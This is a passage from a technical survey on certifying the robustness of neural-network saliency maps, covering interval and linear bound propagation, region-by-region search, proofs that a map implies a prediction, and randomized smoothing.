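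On the personal data, the researchers deliberately biased the training labels against a minority group and measured the sensitive feature's share of the saliency map. The bias showed up much more readily in the maps of networks trained with the penalty. The researchers suggest this is because these networks are closer to linear, which would make their gradients a better summary of their behavior.

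The method does not cover pooling or batch normalisation. Wicker and colleagues could not scale it to VGG-16 because the intervals become too wide to be useful. Their convolutional networks have a little over half a million parameters.

### Keeping the gradient small on a shortcut

Three years later, two researchers from the groups behind that work and a co-author used the same box to stop classifiers from relying on irrelevant pixels. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, start from training images on which a person or program has marked such pixels. An older method, "right for the right reasons", penalises the gradient on the marked pixels at each training image. Since the gradient can change a short distance away, Ghitu and colleagues instead penalise the largest value it can reach when those pixels change:

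loss + λ · max over ξ of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖.

Here m is 1 on the marked pixels and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ξ is a change of at most ε. Finding this maximum exactly is intractable, so one substitute samples random changes, another searches with an attack, and a third, Cert-R4, computes an upper bound with intervals.

In one test, each digit in the training set has a grey corner patch whose shade indicates the digit. At test time, the shade is random. On the worst group of test images, ordinary training was 22.4% accurate, the older gradient penalty 85.4%, and Cert-R4 94.7%. Cert-R4 also did best on skin images with artificial patches (78.1%) and on photographs of plants (82.3%). On real skin-cancer images, where coloured patches appear only on benign lesions, random sampling did better than Cert-R4 (78.2% against 71.5%), though the results varied a lot between runs.

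The penalty narrowed the intervals much more on the patch than elsewhere. On the digits with patches, the average width on the patch fell from 497 with ordinary training to 0.93 with Cert-R4. On the rest of the image, it fell from 332 to 39.4, so the network kept much more freedom to respond to the digit. These widths are upper limits, and Cert-R4 trains the network to make them small. The true range for the ordinary network could be much less than 497.

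A bound on the gradient's size also limits how much the score can change. If the gradient on the marked pixels never exceeds length d, changing only those pixels by a total distance r changes the score by at most d·r, because the change in score is the integral of the gradient along the path. Ghitu and colleagues prove a weaker bound with an extra term for curvature. Unlike the argument above, their proof assumes that a small gradient implies small second derivatives, which is false in general. For example, sin(100x)/100 has a slope of at most 1 but a second derivative as large as 100.

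The objective above penalises the size of the gradient, but the printed formula for Cert-R4 measures how far the gradient can move from its value at the training image. Under that formula, a network with a large but constant gradient on the patch would receive no penalty, even though it relies heavily on the patch. The guarantee about the score requires a bound on the gradient's size instead. The box also gives this bound, which at pixel i is the larger of |L_i| and |U_i|.

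Like the original method, Cert-R4 scales poorly to larger networks. The paper reports ResNet-18 results for the sampling and attack versions but not for Cert-R4. On smaller networks, Cert-R4's accuracy dropped quickly when the number of layers changed. Ghitu and colleagues suggest tighter bounds, such as those of CROWN, as a next step.

### Tighter limits

*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018), which predates both of these papers, gives tighter bounds on gradients by using the signs of the derivatives to remove some of the uncertainty. Suppose the derivative arriving at an undecided ReLU is certain to be positive. To find the largest possible gradient entry, one can set the unit's slope to 1 if the weight from the unit to the layer below is positive and to 0 if it is negative. With the slope fixed, the two neighbouring weight matrices merge into one. Doing this wherever a sign is known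 leaves a shallower network, on which the algorithm repeats the procedure. The running time is at most that of a simple interval method times the number of layers.

RecurJac also works for smooth activations such as the sigmoid. The researchers used it to find regions where the gradient is never zero, which rules out the blank maps that trivially satisfy many specifications. A region qualifies if at least one pixel's interval excludes zero. The radius of these regions shrank steadily as networks became deeper.

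When the sign of the arriving derivative is unknown, RecurJac falls back on plain intervals. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, improve on this case by treating the backward pass as extra layers of the network and applying linear bounds to them. Let J be the arriving derivative, with limits L < 0 < U, and let a be an unknown slope between 0 and 1. Then J·a lies between the lines

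L·(U − J)/(U − L) and U·(J − L)/(U − L).

RecurJac uses the constants L and U as bounds instead of lines. With L = −1.5 and U = 1.5, the constants are 3 apart, while the lines are always 1.5 apart. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines is tighter. The lines also bound the outgoing derivative in terms of J, which preserves some of the cancellation in later layers.

To go further, the method splits undecided ReLUs into their two states, as α,β-CROWN does. The two-pixel network shows why linear bounds make better use of such a split. Over the whole square, they also give 5 at first. With the second unit off, the limit is 3. With it on, the gradient is (2a1 − 2, −a1 − 2), and

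|g1| + |g2| = (2 − 2a1) + (2 + a1) = 4 − a1,

which is at most 4, the exact answer. Plain intervals still give 5 after the same split, because they bound the two entries separately by 2 and 3.

Shi and colleagues measured the limits on Σ|g_i| for two MNIST networks, averaged over 100 test images:

| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 3,257 | 80,240 |
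| RecurJac | 1,091 | 12,515 |
| Linear bounds | 688 | 5,473 |
| Linear bounds with up to a minute of splitting | 397 | 5,459 |

Splitting helped a lot on the fully connected network but hardly at all on the convolutional one, presumably because a minute is too short to split enough of the convolutional network's units. Jordan and Dimakis's exact solver had only reached a limit of 14,219 on the fully connected network when it was stopped after two minutes. On a much smaller network with synthetic data, that solver finished in 16 seconds with 12.13, while linear bounds without splitting gave 12.28 in 7 seconds.

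The implementation uses auto_LiRPA, a general library for bound propagation by Xu and colleagues, which handles convolutions efficiently. RecurJac's original code has to convert a convolution into a large ordinary matrix, and the larger image networks were too big for it. With the library, Shi and colleagues could bound a six-layer network on the small CIFAR-10 photographs in about 30 seconds. The resulting limit was roughly 1.05 million, compared with 12.5 million using RecurJac's constants. Even the lower figure is of little use, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows the score to change by about 4,100 when every pixel moves by one brightness level. *Lipschitz Thinking* reviews networks that avoid this problem by having a small limit built into their design, although a limit on the gradient's total size does not determine which pixel ranks first.

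The same calculation gives limits for each gradient entry, so it can replace plain intervals in all of the checks above. Shi and colleagues used it for claims about signs. They took 100 people from the income data, varied one feature at a time over its full range, and checked whether the predicted chance of a high income always rose with it. They could prove this for 40% of the people when varying age and for 98% when varying hours worked per week. With RecurJac, the figures were 32% and 95%.

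### Keeping the entries together

Another way to avoid the lost dependence is to replace the box with a shape that records which entries move together. A zonotope is such a shape. It consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown factor, and an unknown that affects several entries appears as a single factor in all of them. The gradients of the two-pixel network fit this form directly:

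g = a1·(2, −1) + a2·(−2, −2), with a1 and a2 between 0 and 1.

The zonotope is a parallelogram whose corners are the network's four gradients. The sum |g1| + |g2| is largest at one of the corners, where it is 4, so the zonotope gives the exact limit without splitting. In deeper networks, the unknown factors multiply each other, and the shapes quickly become more complicated.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) handles such products with a more general shape, the constrained polynomial zonotope. It applies this shape to attention weights in language models, which determine how much each word draws on the others. These weights are not gradients, but the paper proves a similar kind of top-k stability for them. The shape preserves the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Intervals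 alone allow the first two to tie at 0.5. With the constraint, the first and third must total at least 0.7, so the second can be no more than 0.3 and the first always ranks higher.

In GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, the researchers compared two attention heads to which earlier research had assigned the same role. They proved that one head keeps its top-ranked word under small changes to the numbers that represent the words in all 60 test sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one. Both heads are in the first layer, where the bounds are fully analytical. For deeper layers, the main results use an error term that the researchers estimate by sampling and multiply by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The paper calls these results sound and reports no counterexamples in 450 tests, but they are weaker than a proof because a sampled error term can be too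 small.

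## Checking the map one linear region at a time

Interval bounds are loose because each must cover many activation regions. Within a region, a logit's gradient is constant, so a verifier that visited the regions one by one could compute the exact map in each. If every pixel can vary independently, there are far too many regions to visit. Munakata and colleagues make the search possible for small networks by changing the image in only two ways at a time, for example by brightening it and making a patch more opaque. They then search a plane, with one axis for each change, instead of a 784-dimensional space.

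### Image changes as extra layers

To search over the changes, Munakata and colleagues need a network that takes the amounts of change as input, so they put extra layers in front of the classifier. These layers store the original image as constants and pass the changed image to the classifier. The idea comes from *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019), which used it to verify labels. With such layers, ordinary label verifiers certified changes two to three orders of magnitude larger than when they treated each change as a box of independent pixel changes.

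Brightening adds the same amount to every pixel, and a patch adds an amount to every pixel in a fixed rectangle. Translation blends two copies of the image that lie one pixel apart, so a shift of half a pixel is their average. All three are linear in the amount of change, but the result v can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Two ReLUs per pixel bring it back into range:

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(v)).

The inner ReLU replaces negative values with 0, and the outer one replaces values above 1 with 1. A 28-by-28-pixel image needs 1,568 of these ReLUs, more than most of the tested classifiers contain.

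Munakata and colleagues say the method also works for any other change that ReLU layers can represent or closely approximate. Rotation would need an approximation because the new pixel values depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. A proof would then cover only the approximate images, unless somebody also bounded the approximation error.

### The walk

The extra layers and the classifier together form a single ReLU network with two inputs. Its activation regions are polygons in the plane. The walk starts at the polygon that contains the original image, where both amounts are zero, and repeats four steps:

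1. Take a pattern from the queue and write its polygon as a list of linear inequalities, one for each unit.
2. For each unit that could switch somewhere in the allowed range, solve a small linear program to find out whether its switching line forms an edge of the polygon.
3. For each edge, flip that unit's state. This gives the pattern on the other side, which joins the queue unless the walk has already seen it.
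4. Check the property inside the polygon.

Munakata and colleagues credit the first walk of this kind to *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019). That method moves outwards from an image, crossing the nearest edge each time, and stops when the nearest edge lies on the decision boundary. The distance to that edge is the largest radius within which the label stays the same.

In step 4, a linear program checks the label by finding the score's minimum, since the score is linear inside the polygon. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass at any sample image from the polygon. If the map should stay the same, as under brightening, its distance from the original map is constant throughout the polygon. If the image moves, the expected map moves with it, and the distance varies within the polygon. As long as the expected map changes linearly, the distance is a convex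 function of the amounts, so its largest value occurs at a corner and a convex optimiser can find its smallest. The polygon satisfies attention robustness if the largest distance is at most the threshold δ.

The low dimension helps because regions on a plane have few neighbours. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that for almost all weights, a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, where d is the number of inputs. This bound is 4 for two inputs and 1,568 for 784 pixels, regardless of the network's size. The number of regions also rises steeply with d. In trained networks with four layers of 16 units, Gaines and Bi counted an average of 624,000 regions with four inputs and about 5 million with five.

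"Almost all weights" excludes networks in which two units switch along the same line, but brightening routinely produces such networks. Two equally bright pixels reach 1 at the same time, so the pattern with only one of their units flipped has a polygon with no area. Munakata and colleagues' pseudo-code flips one unit at a time, so a program that follows it must be able to pass through these polygons to reach the actual neighbouring region.

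### Brightening the two-pixel image

Take the image (0.6, 0.2) and add β to both pixels, with β between 0 and 0.8. There is only one amount here, so the regions are intervals:

| β | Image | Score s | Gradient | Distance from the original map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | (0.6 + β, 0.2 + β) | 1 + β | (2, −1) | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | (0.6 + β, 0.2 + β) | 1.4 − 3β | (0, −3) | 2.83 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | (1, 0.2 + β) | 1.4 − 3β | (0, −3) | 2.83 |

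The walk starts at β = 0. The classifier's second unit receives 2β − 0.2, so it switches on at β = 0.1, the first edge. The next edge is at β = 0.4, where pixel 1 reaches full brightness and its clipping unit switches. This changes the combined network's pattern but not the classifier's, so the map stays the same.

In the second interval, the score reaches its minimum of 0.2 at β = 0.4, so the label is A for every β up to 0.4. In the third interval, the score falls from 0.2 to −1, and the label changes to B at about 0.47. A proof over the whole box of radius 0.4 would have failed, because that box also contains images of class B.

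The map changes at β = 0.1, much earlier than the label. With δ = 2, the walk shows that attention robustness holds up to 0.1 and fails beyond it. With the published δ of 3.0, it holds over the whole range.

### The printed proof that the map is constant

The method depends on the classifier's map being the same for all images that come from one region of the combined network. Munakata and colleagues state this as their Lemma 1 and derive it from a version of the chain rule. For brightening, their formula reads

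∂s/∂x_i = (ds/dβ) / (dx_i/dβ).

This would be correct if pixel i were the only one that changed. When several pixels change, the chain rule adds up their effects:

ds/dβ = Σ_i (∂s/∂x_i) · (dx_i/dβ).

In the first interval above, the score and both pixels rise at rate 1. The printed formula therefore gives the gradient (1, 1), but the true gradient is (2, −1). The true gradient's entries add up to 1, as the correct rule requires, but a single rate of change cannot determine two unknowns. In the third interval, only pixel 2 still changes, so the formula gives the correct value of −3 for pixel 2 but divides by zero for pixel 1.

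The lemma is still true, for a simpler reason. An activation pattern of the combined network lists the state of every unit, including the classifier's. All images from one region therefore share the classifier's activation pattern, and the classifier's gradient depends only on that pattern. The paper's appendix illustrates this with the three-pixel image (1, 0.5, 0.1), which is darkened by θ and passed to two ReLUs that receive x1 + x2 and x1 + x3. For θ between 0.5 and 1, the second and third pixels are black and both ReLUs are on.

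The search takes the gradient from the classifier's weights at a sample image, not from the faulty formula, so the mistake does not affect the results.

The appendix example has a small problem at the endpoint θ = 1, where the whole image is black and both ReLUs receive zero. The paper defines a ReLU as off at zero, so the map is blank at that one point, although the stated interval includes it.

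### Following the outer boundary

Visiting every polygon is slow even on a plane. In the experiments, the full walk timed out in 59 of 120 runs on the two smallest network sizes. Munakata and colleagues' main algorithm, the geometric boundary search, therefore looks only for the outer boundary of the robust zone. This zone contains every point that can be reached from the original image without passing through a non-robust point.

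The search first moves away from the original image along a straight line, always continuing from the polygon farthest out. When it reaches a polygon on or near the boundary, it follows the boundary and skips polygons that are not close to it. If the boundary only surrounds a small unsafe pocket inside the zone, following it leads back to the straight line on the far side of the pocket, and the search continues outwards from there.

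Munakata and colleagues prove that the search always explores the outer boundary if that boundary separates the original image from the opposite corner of the allowed range. Otherwise, the search may miss the boundary. They acknowledge that even a successful search only outlines the zone and does not prove a claim about everything inside, because the zone can contain pockets that the search never reached. An engineer who needs to prove a claim "for all changes in this range" still has to use the full walk.

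The map's boundary is harder to follow than the label's. The score changes continuously, so it usually reaches zero inside a polygon, which the search can then identify as lying on the boundary. The map, however, jumps between polygons, so under brightening each polygon is either wholly acceptable or wholly unacceptable, and none lies on the boundary. The search therefore counts a polygon as near the boundary if its distance is within a margin w of δ. The experiments used w = 0.2.

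If the distance jumped from 2.5 to 3.5, neither polygon would fall within 0.2 of the threshold 3.0. As the pseudo-code is written, the search could then lose the boundary it was following. The theorem does not address this case, and its guarantee probably needs a margin of at least half the largest jump across the boundary.

### The experiments

Munakata and colleagues tested twelve networks, six trained on MNIST digits and six on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Eight were fully connected, with 100 to 800 ReLUs in 2 to 16 layers. The other four were convolutional, with 2,028 or 14,824 ReLUs.

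The experiments used ten images from each dataset that the networks had not seen in training. Each image was tested with three pairs of changes: brightness and patch, translation and patch, and translation and brightness. This gave 60 runs for each network size, and each run was limited to two hours and 30 GiB of memory. The maps were signed gradients, compared by Euclidean distance.

| ReLUs in the classifier | Label search finished | Map search finished | Map search timed out | Map search ran out of memory |
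|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 49 | 11 | 0 |
| 200 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 0 |
| 400 | 60 | 43 | 17 | 0 |
| 800 | 60 | 31 | 28 | 1 |
| 2,028 | 60 | 19 | 33 | 8 |
| 14,824 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 56 |

The map search timed out in 103 of 360 runs and the label search in none. Munakata and colleagues explain that the map search visited more polygons, partly because a margin of 0.2 made it explore a wider strip than necessary. The difference in timeouts therefore doesn't show how much harder the map is to check inside a single polygon. Among the runs that finished, running time correlated strongly with the number of polygons visited and even more strongly with the number of possible edges tested. A better choice of w might prevent some of the timeouts, but how to choose it is an open problem.

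The reported median time grew exponentially with the number of units for every version of the search. Tests on six network sizes with a two-hour limit are not enough to establish the exact rate. But both searches ran out of memory in 56 of 60 runs on the largest networks, which supports the conclusion that the method cannot handle a classifier like VGG-16.

The map search found only robust polygons in 14 of the 49 runs that finished for networks with 100 ReLUs, and in 28 of the 31 that finished for networks with 800. These counts don't show that larger networks have steadier maps, because the threshold was 3.0 for every network even though the scale of the gradient differs between them. The 28 runs that timed out at 800 ReLUs may also have been mostly the less robust ones.

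Munakata and colleagues argue that the map's boundary is useful even to someone who cares only about labels. In one example, changing the brightness of a handwritten 8 disrupts its saliency map but leaves its label unchanged. They also observed that a change that disrupts the map is more likely to cause a wrong label when combined with a second change. This would let an engineer find dangerous combinations by testing changes separately. However, they support this observation with individual examples and do not measure how often it holds.

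### Limits and later work

The method is limited in scale and lacks clear rules for choosing δ and w. Munakata and colleagues also note that it needs a rule for how the map should change when the image does, and that some kinds of image change have no such rule. They add that it does not support max-pooling, though rewriting the maximum with ReLUs would probably solve this.

No later tool appears to verify saliency maps by walking through regions, but the method has been used for other problems. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to explain networks, with the aim of finding only the regions that a system can reach in practice. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, check safety certificates for control systems by visiting only the regions that a boundary crosses.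 They start from one such region and move to neighbours that the boundary also crosses, which finds the whole boundary if it is connected. They need no margin like w because their boundary is where a continuous output equals zero.

Several programs list all regions instead. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) surveys them and proves that even counting regions is hard. The fastest appears to be the one presented in *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026). It finds the regions that the first layer creates, then divides each separately according to the next layer. Since the pieces never overlap, many processors can work on them without sharing a list of visited patterns. When several units switch along the same line, the program flips them together, which avoids the empty polygons that brightening would produce.

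Yarbrough and colleagues use the program to prove that control systems return to a resting state. The property they check includes a network's gradient, which they treat as a constant in each region, as Munakata and colleagues do. For a simulated arm with two joints and four inputs, checking region by region took 143 seconds. The tool α,β-CROWN and the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition both worked on the whole range at once, and neither finished within an hour.

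Their speed tests suggest that the 2022 timeouts were due more to the software of the time than to the problem itself. On a network with two inputs and 1,064 ReLUs, the program listed all 280,217 regions in 78 seconds. On one with eight inputs, it listed 6.37 million in under 16 minutes. Two earlier programs failed to finish either network within an hour. The comparison with Munakata and colleagues is rough, because the networks differ and the newer program ran on 64 processor cores instead of 4 threads. But once a program has listed the regions, computing a small network's map takes one forward and one backward pass per region, so a full check of a few hundred thousand regions should be practical.

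## Proving that a given map implies a given prediction

The methods described so far examine how an image's map behaves as the image changes. In *Towards Robust Saliency Maps*, Le, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2025) ask whether every input that produces a certain vanilla gradient map must receive a certain class, a property they call saliency-robustness. This property isn't defined relative to an original image or a radius, so it covers images that look nothing alike as long as they share the map.

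Le and colleagues were responding to the problem that people can be misled when they judge a saliency method by eye. In his doctoral thesis, *Verifying Explanations for Neural Networks*, Le (2024) asks whether an explanation makes sense because the network processes the input much as a person would, or because the explanation merely redraws the input regardless of what the network computes. A proof that the map implies the prediction would at least connect the map to the network's output.

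Le and colleagues combined the verifiers Marabou and CROWN to find such proofs. They tested the method on a synthetic dataset and on MNIST digits, and concluded that the vanilla gradient is "surprisingly effective as a certification for the predicted output". The value of such a certification depends on what counts as the same map and on how many images share it.

### What the claim covers

Let M(x) be the map at image x, m a particular map and c a class. The claim is

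for every possible image x: if M(x) = m, then the network assigns x to class c.

A counterexample to saliency-robustness is an image that has the map m but a class other than c. To find one, a search has to change the label while keeping the map. Attacks that change the map while keeping the label are no evidence against saliency-robustness, because it doesn't require every image of class c to have the map m.

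The proof shows that no image the network classifies differently could produce the same map. An attacker who changes the label of an image with this map must therefore change the map too. The proof is not needed to find the original image's label, because the program that draws the map has already computed it.

It is not obvious that a map should ever determine a class. Inside one activation region, the score is

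s(x) = g·x + b,

where g is the gradient and b is a constant for that region. The map shows g but not b. If we subtract 2 from the score of the two-pixel network, every map stays the same but every image moves to class B, because the original score never exceeds 2. Any link between map and class therefore depends on the constants as well as on the slopes. In a network without bias terms, b is always zero and the score equals g·x. A signed map with no negative entries then rules out a negative score, since pixel values are never negative.

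Whether a map implies a prediction also depends on which score is mapped. If we again add 5x2 to both logits of the two-pixel network, the map of A's logit highlights pixel 2 in all four activation regions. Pixel 1 is then never highlighted, so the claim "if pixel 1 is highlighted, the class is A" is vacuously true. Analysts often map the score of whichever class the network predicted, so the score can differ from image to image. For ten digits, the verifier would then have to check, for each rival digit, whether an image classified as that digit can have the map m for that digit's own score.

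### When two maps count as the same

Requiring two maps to match exactly makes the premise very narrow. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is the sum of the active units' input weights, each multiplied by that unit's output weight. If the units' rows of input weights are linearly independent and no output weight is zero, each activation pattern has its own gradient. These conditions usually hold when there are fewer units than pixels. An exact signed map then identifies a single activation region, so the claim covers only images in that region.

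A linear program can test the claim that a map implies class A without searching over activation patterns. It fixes the pattern of one image with that map and minimises the score over the pattern's region. If the minimum is zero or less, the claim is false. When the decision boundary runs through the inside of a region, images in that region on both sides of the boundary have the same gradient, so their map implies neither class. Almost any ReLU classifier has some maps like this, because its boundary has to run through some regions.

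A coarser premise covers more images than an exact map does. It might specify only which pixels are in the top k, for example, or give each entry rounded to a few levels. The resulting claim is harder to prove, because a coarse premise usually admits many activation patterns and the claim has to hold in all of them.

### Two queries on the two-pixel network

One such claim is that if pixel 1 is strictly highlighted, meaning |g1| > |g2|, then the class is A. The solver searches the whole square for a counterexample, which would be an image with |g1| > |g2| and s ≤ 0. Of the network's four activation patterns, only "on, off" satisfies the premise, and its score is 2x1 − x2. The first unit is on only if 2x1 − x2 > 0, so every image that satisfies the premise has class A, which proves the claim.

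This proof depends on PyTorch's convention that a unit with input zero is off. The solver allows either state at zero, so it may return the image (0.2, 0.4), where the first unit's input is zero. If that unit counts as on, the image has the gradient (2, −1) and a score of 0, so its class is B and the claim is false.

If the premise is instead "pixel 2 is strictly highlighted", only "on, on" satisfies it, and there the score is 2 − 3x2, which is zero or less when x2 is at least 2/3. The solver can return (0.6, 0.9), where the units receive 0.3 and 0.5 and the score is 0.3 − 2·0.5 = −0.7. This input is in class B, so the claim that the premise implies class A is false. The claim that it implies class B is also false, because (0.72, 0.32) has the same map, (0, 3), and is in class A.

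The areas of the regions show how informative each map is. The map highlights pixel 1 in a third of the square. Every image there is in class A, and these images make up 60% of that class. The map highlights pixel 2 in five twelfths of the square, where 53% of the area belongs to A and 47% to B, so knowing only that pixel 2 is highlighted reveals almost nothing about the prediction.

### Why the premise makes verification harder

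The gradient's constraints are the same as in the exact encoding, but the verifier now assumes the condition on the map instead of searching for a violation of it. The input region causes most of the difficulty. If the claim covers only one image's neighbours, bound propagation can settle the state of many ReLUs before the search begins, but if it covers all images, the bounds are so wide that they settle few or none. The condition on the map also restricts the possible activation patterns, as in the two-pixel example, but in a deep network the solver has to derive this restriction through the products in the backward pass.

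Small networks may still be manageable. For label robustness, *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) reports that Marabou always reaches a conclusive answer on networks with one layer of 10 ReLUs. A map query on the same network would be harder because it adds the gradient and covers the whole input space. Le's thesis includes work on a distributed constraint solver because even verification problems that suit existing tools take too long to solve as networks grow.

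### Specifications built from activation patterns

Saliency-robustness grew out of earlier work that all four of the saliency paper's researchers had worked on, in which the premise was an activation pattern. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, objected that verifying small boxes around known images gives little assurance about new ones. The largest radius for MNIST in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but any two images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel. Enlarging the boxes doesn't help, because they soon contain misclassified images.

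Images of the same digit tend to switch many of the same units on and off. To find these shared states, the researchers count how often each unit is on across a digit's training images. Given a number δ such as 0.99, the digit's pattern requires a unit to be on if it is on for at least a share δ of those images, and off if it is on for at most 1 − δ. All other units are free. Lowering δ makes the pattern stricter by adding more units to it. The researchers then need to verify that the network classifies every image that follows the pattern as that digit.

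This premise helps a solver because it fixes the states of many ReLUs in advance, which leaves fewer cases to split. A premise about the map does not directly fix these states.

For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, Marabou proved the claim on a network with four layers of 256 units. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, or 84%, while boxes around the training images covered none of them. With δ = 1, the pattern covers 1,124 of the test images but is too loose to prove the claim. Even within 0.2 of one example image, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong digits.

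Geng and colleagues also checked whether one image could follow the patterns of two different digits. They proved that no image can do this for any pair of digits when δ = 0.99, but they could construct such an image for every pair when δ = 1. An image can't be in two classes at once, so for δ = 1 at least one pattern in each pair fails to imply its digit, and at most one of the ten patterns can be a valid certificate.

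Requiring 99% agreement fixes the state of many units that the proof doesn't need. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, therefore free the units one at a time and ask Marabou after each step whether the class is still certain. If the proof fails or takes more than five minutes, the unit goes back into the pattern. The results for three digits on the same network of 1,024 units were as follows:

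| Digit | Units in the original pattern | Test images covered | Units in the reduced pattern | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 71.5% | 480 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 70.1% | 491 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 75.2% | 506 | 97.5% |

The reduced patterns cover nearly every test image, which is strong evidence that such a premise can be broad and still provable. Two details limit the comparison with the first paper. The starting coverage for the digit 1 is 70% here but was 84% there, although both papers used the same competition network and δ = 0.99. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* also accepts patterns that imply the class only within a box around an image, which is a weaker claim than implying it on their own.

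The reduction for the digit 0 took 751 calls to Marabou, which could have taken up to 63 hours at five minutes each. A version that frees random groups of units needed 33 calls and reached 93% coverage. Neither version works for VGG-19, whose fully connected layers alone have 8,192 units. For that network, the researchers used attacked images to estimate which units matter, without a proof. Each resulting pattern covered about 40% of the training images of its class, and no attacked image followed the pattern of its original class. However, the attacks tried only to change the label, so an attack that also tried to preserve the pattern might succeed.

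*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) contrasts activation patterns with its own specifications for computer systems, which can carry over to other networks and which experts can check against what they know. A saliency map is also easier to check than an activation pattern, because an analyst can compare its highlighted pixels with the object in the image. But a proof about the map still applies to only one network. More recently, *Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* proposed two kinds of verified explanation, one in terms of the input and the other in terms of the network's internal representations.

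### Certificates that explain nothing

A map can guarantee a class without showing which pixels led to it. Adding 3 to the two-pixel network's score raises the lowest score in the square from −1 to 2, so every image is now in class A and no change to pixel 1 can change the prediction. The maps stay the same, and "if pixel 1 is highlighted, the class is A" is still true. It is not vacuously true, because pixel 1 is highlighted in a third of the square.

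Rerunning the verifier without the premise about the map can detect this case. If the verifier still proves the conclusion, the map contributed nothing to the proof. This check complements Gurfinkel and Chechik's vacuity test, which changes the conclusion instead.

The check doesn't catch every misleading certificate. Heo and colleagues trained classifiers whose maps highlight the border of every image. Suppose someone trained a network to highlight the left border for one class and the right border for another. Each map would imply its class, and the proof would fail without the map as a premise, so the certificate would pass the check even if the borders were irrelevant to the decision. Finding out whether the highlighted pixels influence the prediction requires a separate test that changes them.

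Saliency-robustness can also reward a method that ignores the network, which is the behaviour Le's thesis warns about. For example, a method could return the input image as its map. Each map would then belong to exactly one image, which has exactly one class, so every map would imply a class and the method would pass perfectly, even though it explains nothing. Le proposes verifying explanation methods as a robust way to compare them. A fair comparison requires maps with the same level of detail and results that include how many images each certified map covers. Otherwise, a method can score well by giving nearly every image its own map.

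### Rare maps and unnatural images

A narrower premise makes the proof easier but covers fewer images. Of 892 test images of the digit 5, 874 follow the activation pattern with δ = 1, 677 with δ = 0.99, 226 with δ = 0.95 and only 24 with δ = 0.9. A proof for the last pattern would be correct and its premise satisfiable, but it would apply to fewer than 3% of the fives. A premise based on a detailed saliency map can also cover very few images, so results about saliency-robustness should include the share of unseen images that have a certified map.

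A region's volume is a poor substitute for this share. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* estimates that reducing the pattern for the digit 0 enlarged the region it covers by a factor of 10^8, but over 784 pixels this is an average increase in width of only about 2.4% per pixel. Most of any such region also consists of images nobody would recognise as a digit.

These unrecognisable images also make claims easier to refute. A claim about every possible image covers random noise, so a single noise image with the right map and the wrong class is a counterexample, proving that the map alone doesn't determine the class. Someone who will only apply the network to scanned digits may still find the certificate useful, but would need a premise that describes scanned digits, and nobody knows how to write that exactly.

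A partial remedy is to combine the map with a box around a real image. The box of images within 0.4 of (0.6, 0.2) includes some that the two-pixel network puts in class B, such as (0.2, 0.6). But every image in the box with pixel 2 strictly highlighted has a score of at least 0.2, so the claim that failed over the whole square is true here. The same goes for pixel 1. All the class B images in the box have blank maps, so any image in the box with a highlighted pixel is in class A.

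Geng and colleagues used activation patterns in the same way. They took seven MNIST images that were known not to be robust in the competition benchmarks. After adding the pattern for δ = 0.99 to the premise, they could prove the label of all seven for a radius of 0.05 and of six for a radius of 0.3. On small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, they tested only one rival class per image and could prove the label for three of seven images with a radius of 0.12 and δ = 0.9. In all these cases, the network still misclassifies some neighbours, but the added premise excludes them from the claim, so anyone relying on the proof has to check that each new image satisfies the premise.

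A proof that a map implies a prediction guarantees what the network will answer, but not that the answer is correct. With δ = 0.99, 24 of the 10,000 MNIST test images follow the pattern of a digit other than their official label. If that pattern implies its digit, the network must contradict the label. Geng and colleagues show several such images and argue that the labels are wrong, rather than the network. A proof about the network can't settle whether the labels are wrong, because its specification doesn't define what a handwritten digit is.

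## Certifying a smoothed map when the network is large

A photograph classifier can have millions of ReLUs, which is too many for a solver and usually leaves interval bounds too wide to prove anything. Randomized smoothing works at this size because it runs the network without analysing its weights. It adds random noise to the image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and either averages the maps or takes a vote among them. One can then prove that the combined map changes little near the original image. The proof holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%, because it relies on a finite sample of copies.

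Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, were the first to certify maps this way, extending a result that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had proved for labels. Take any number h(x) between 0 and 1 that depends on the image, such as 1 if pixel i is in the top k and 0 if it isn't. Let h̄(x) be its average over copies of x with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel. For any change δ of Euclidean length ‖δ‖,

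|Φ⁻¹(h̄(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(h̄(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖/σ,

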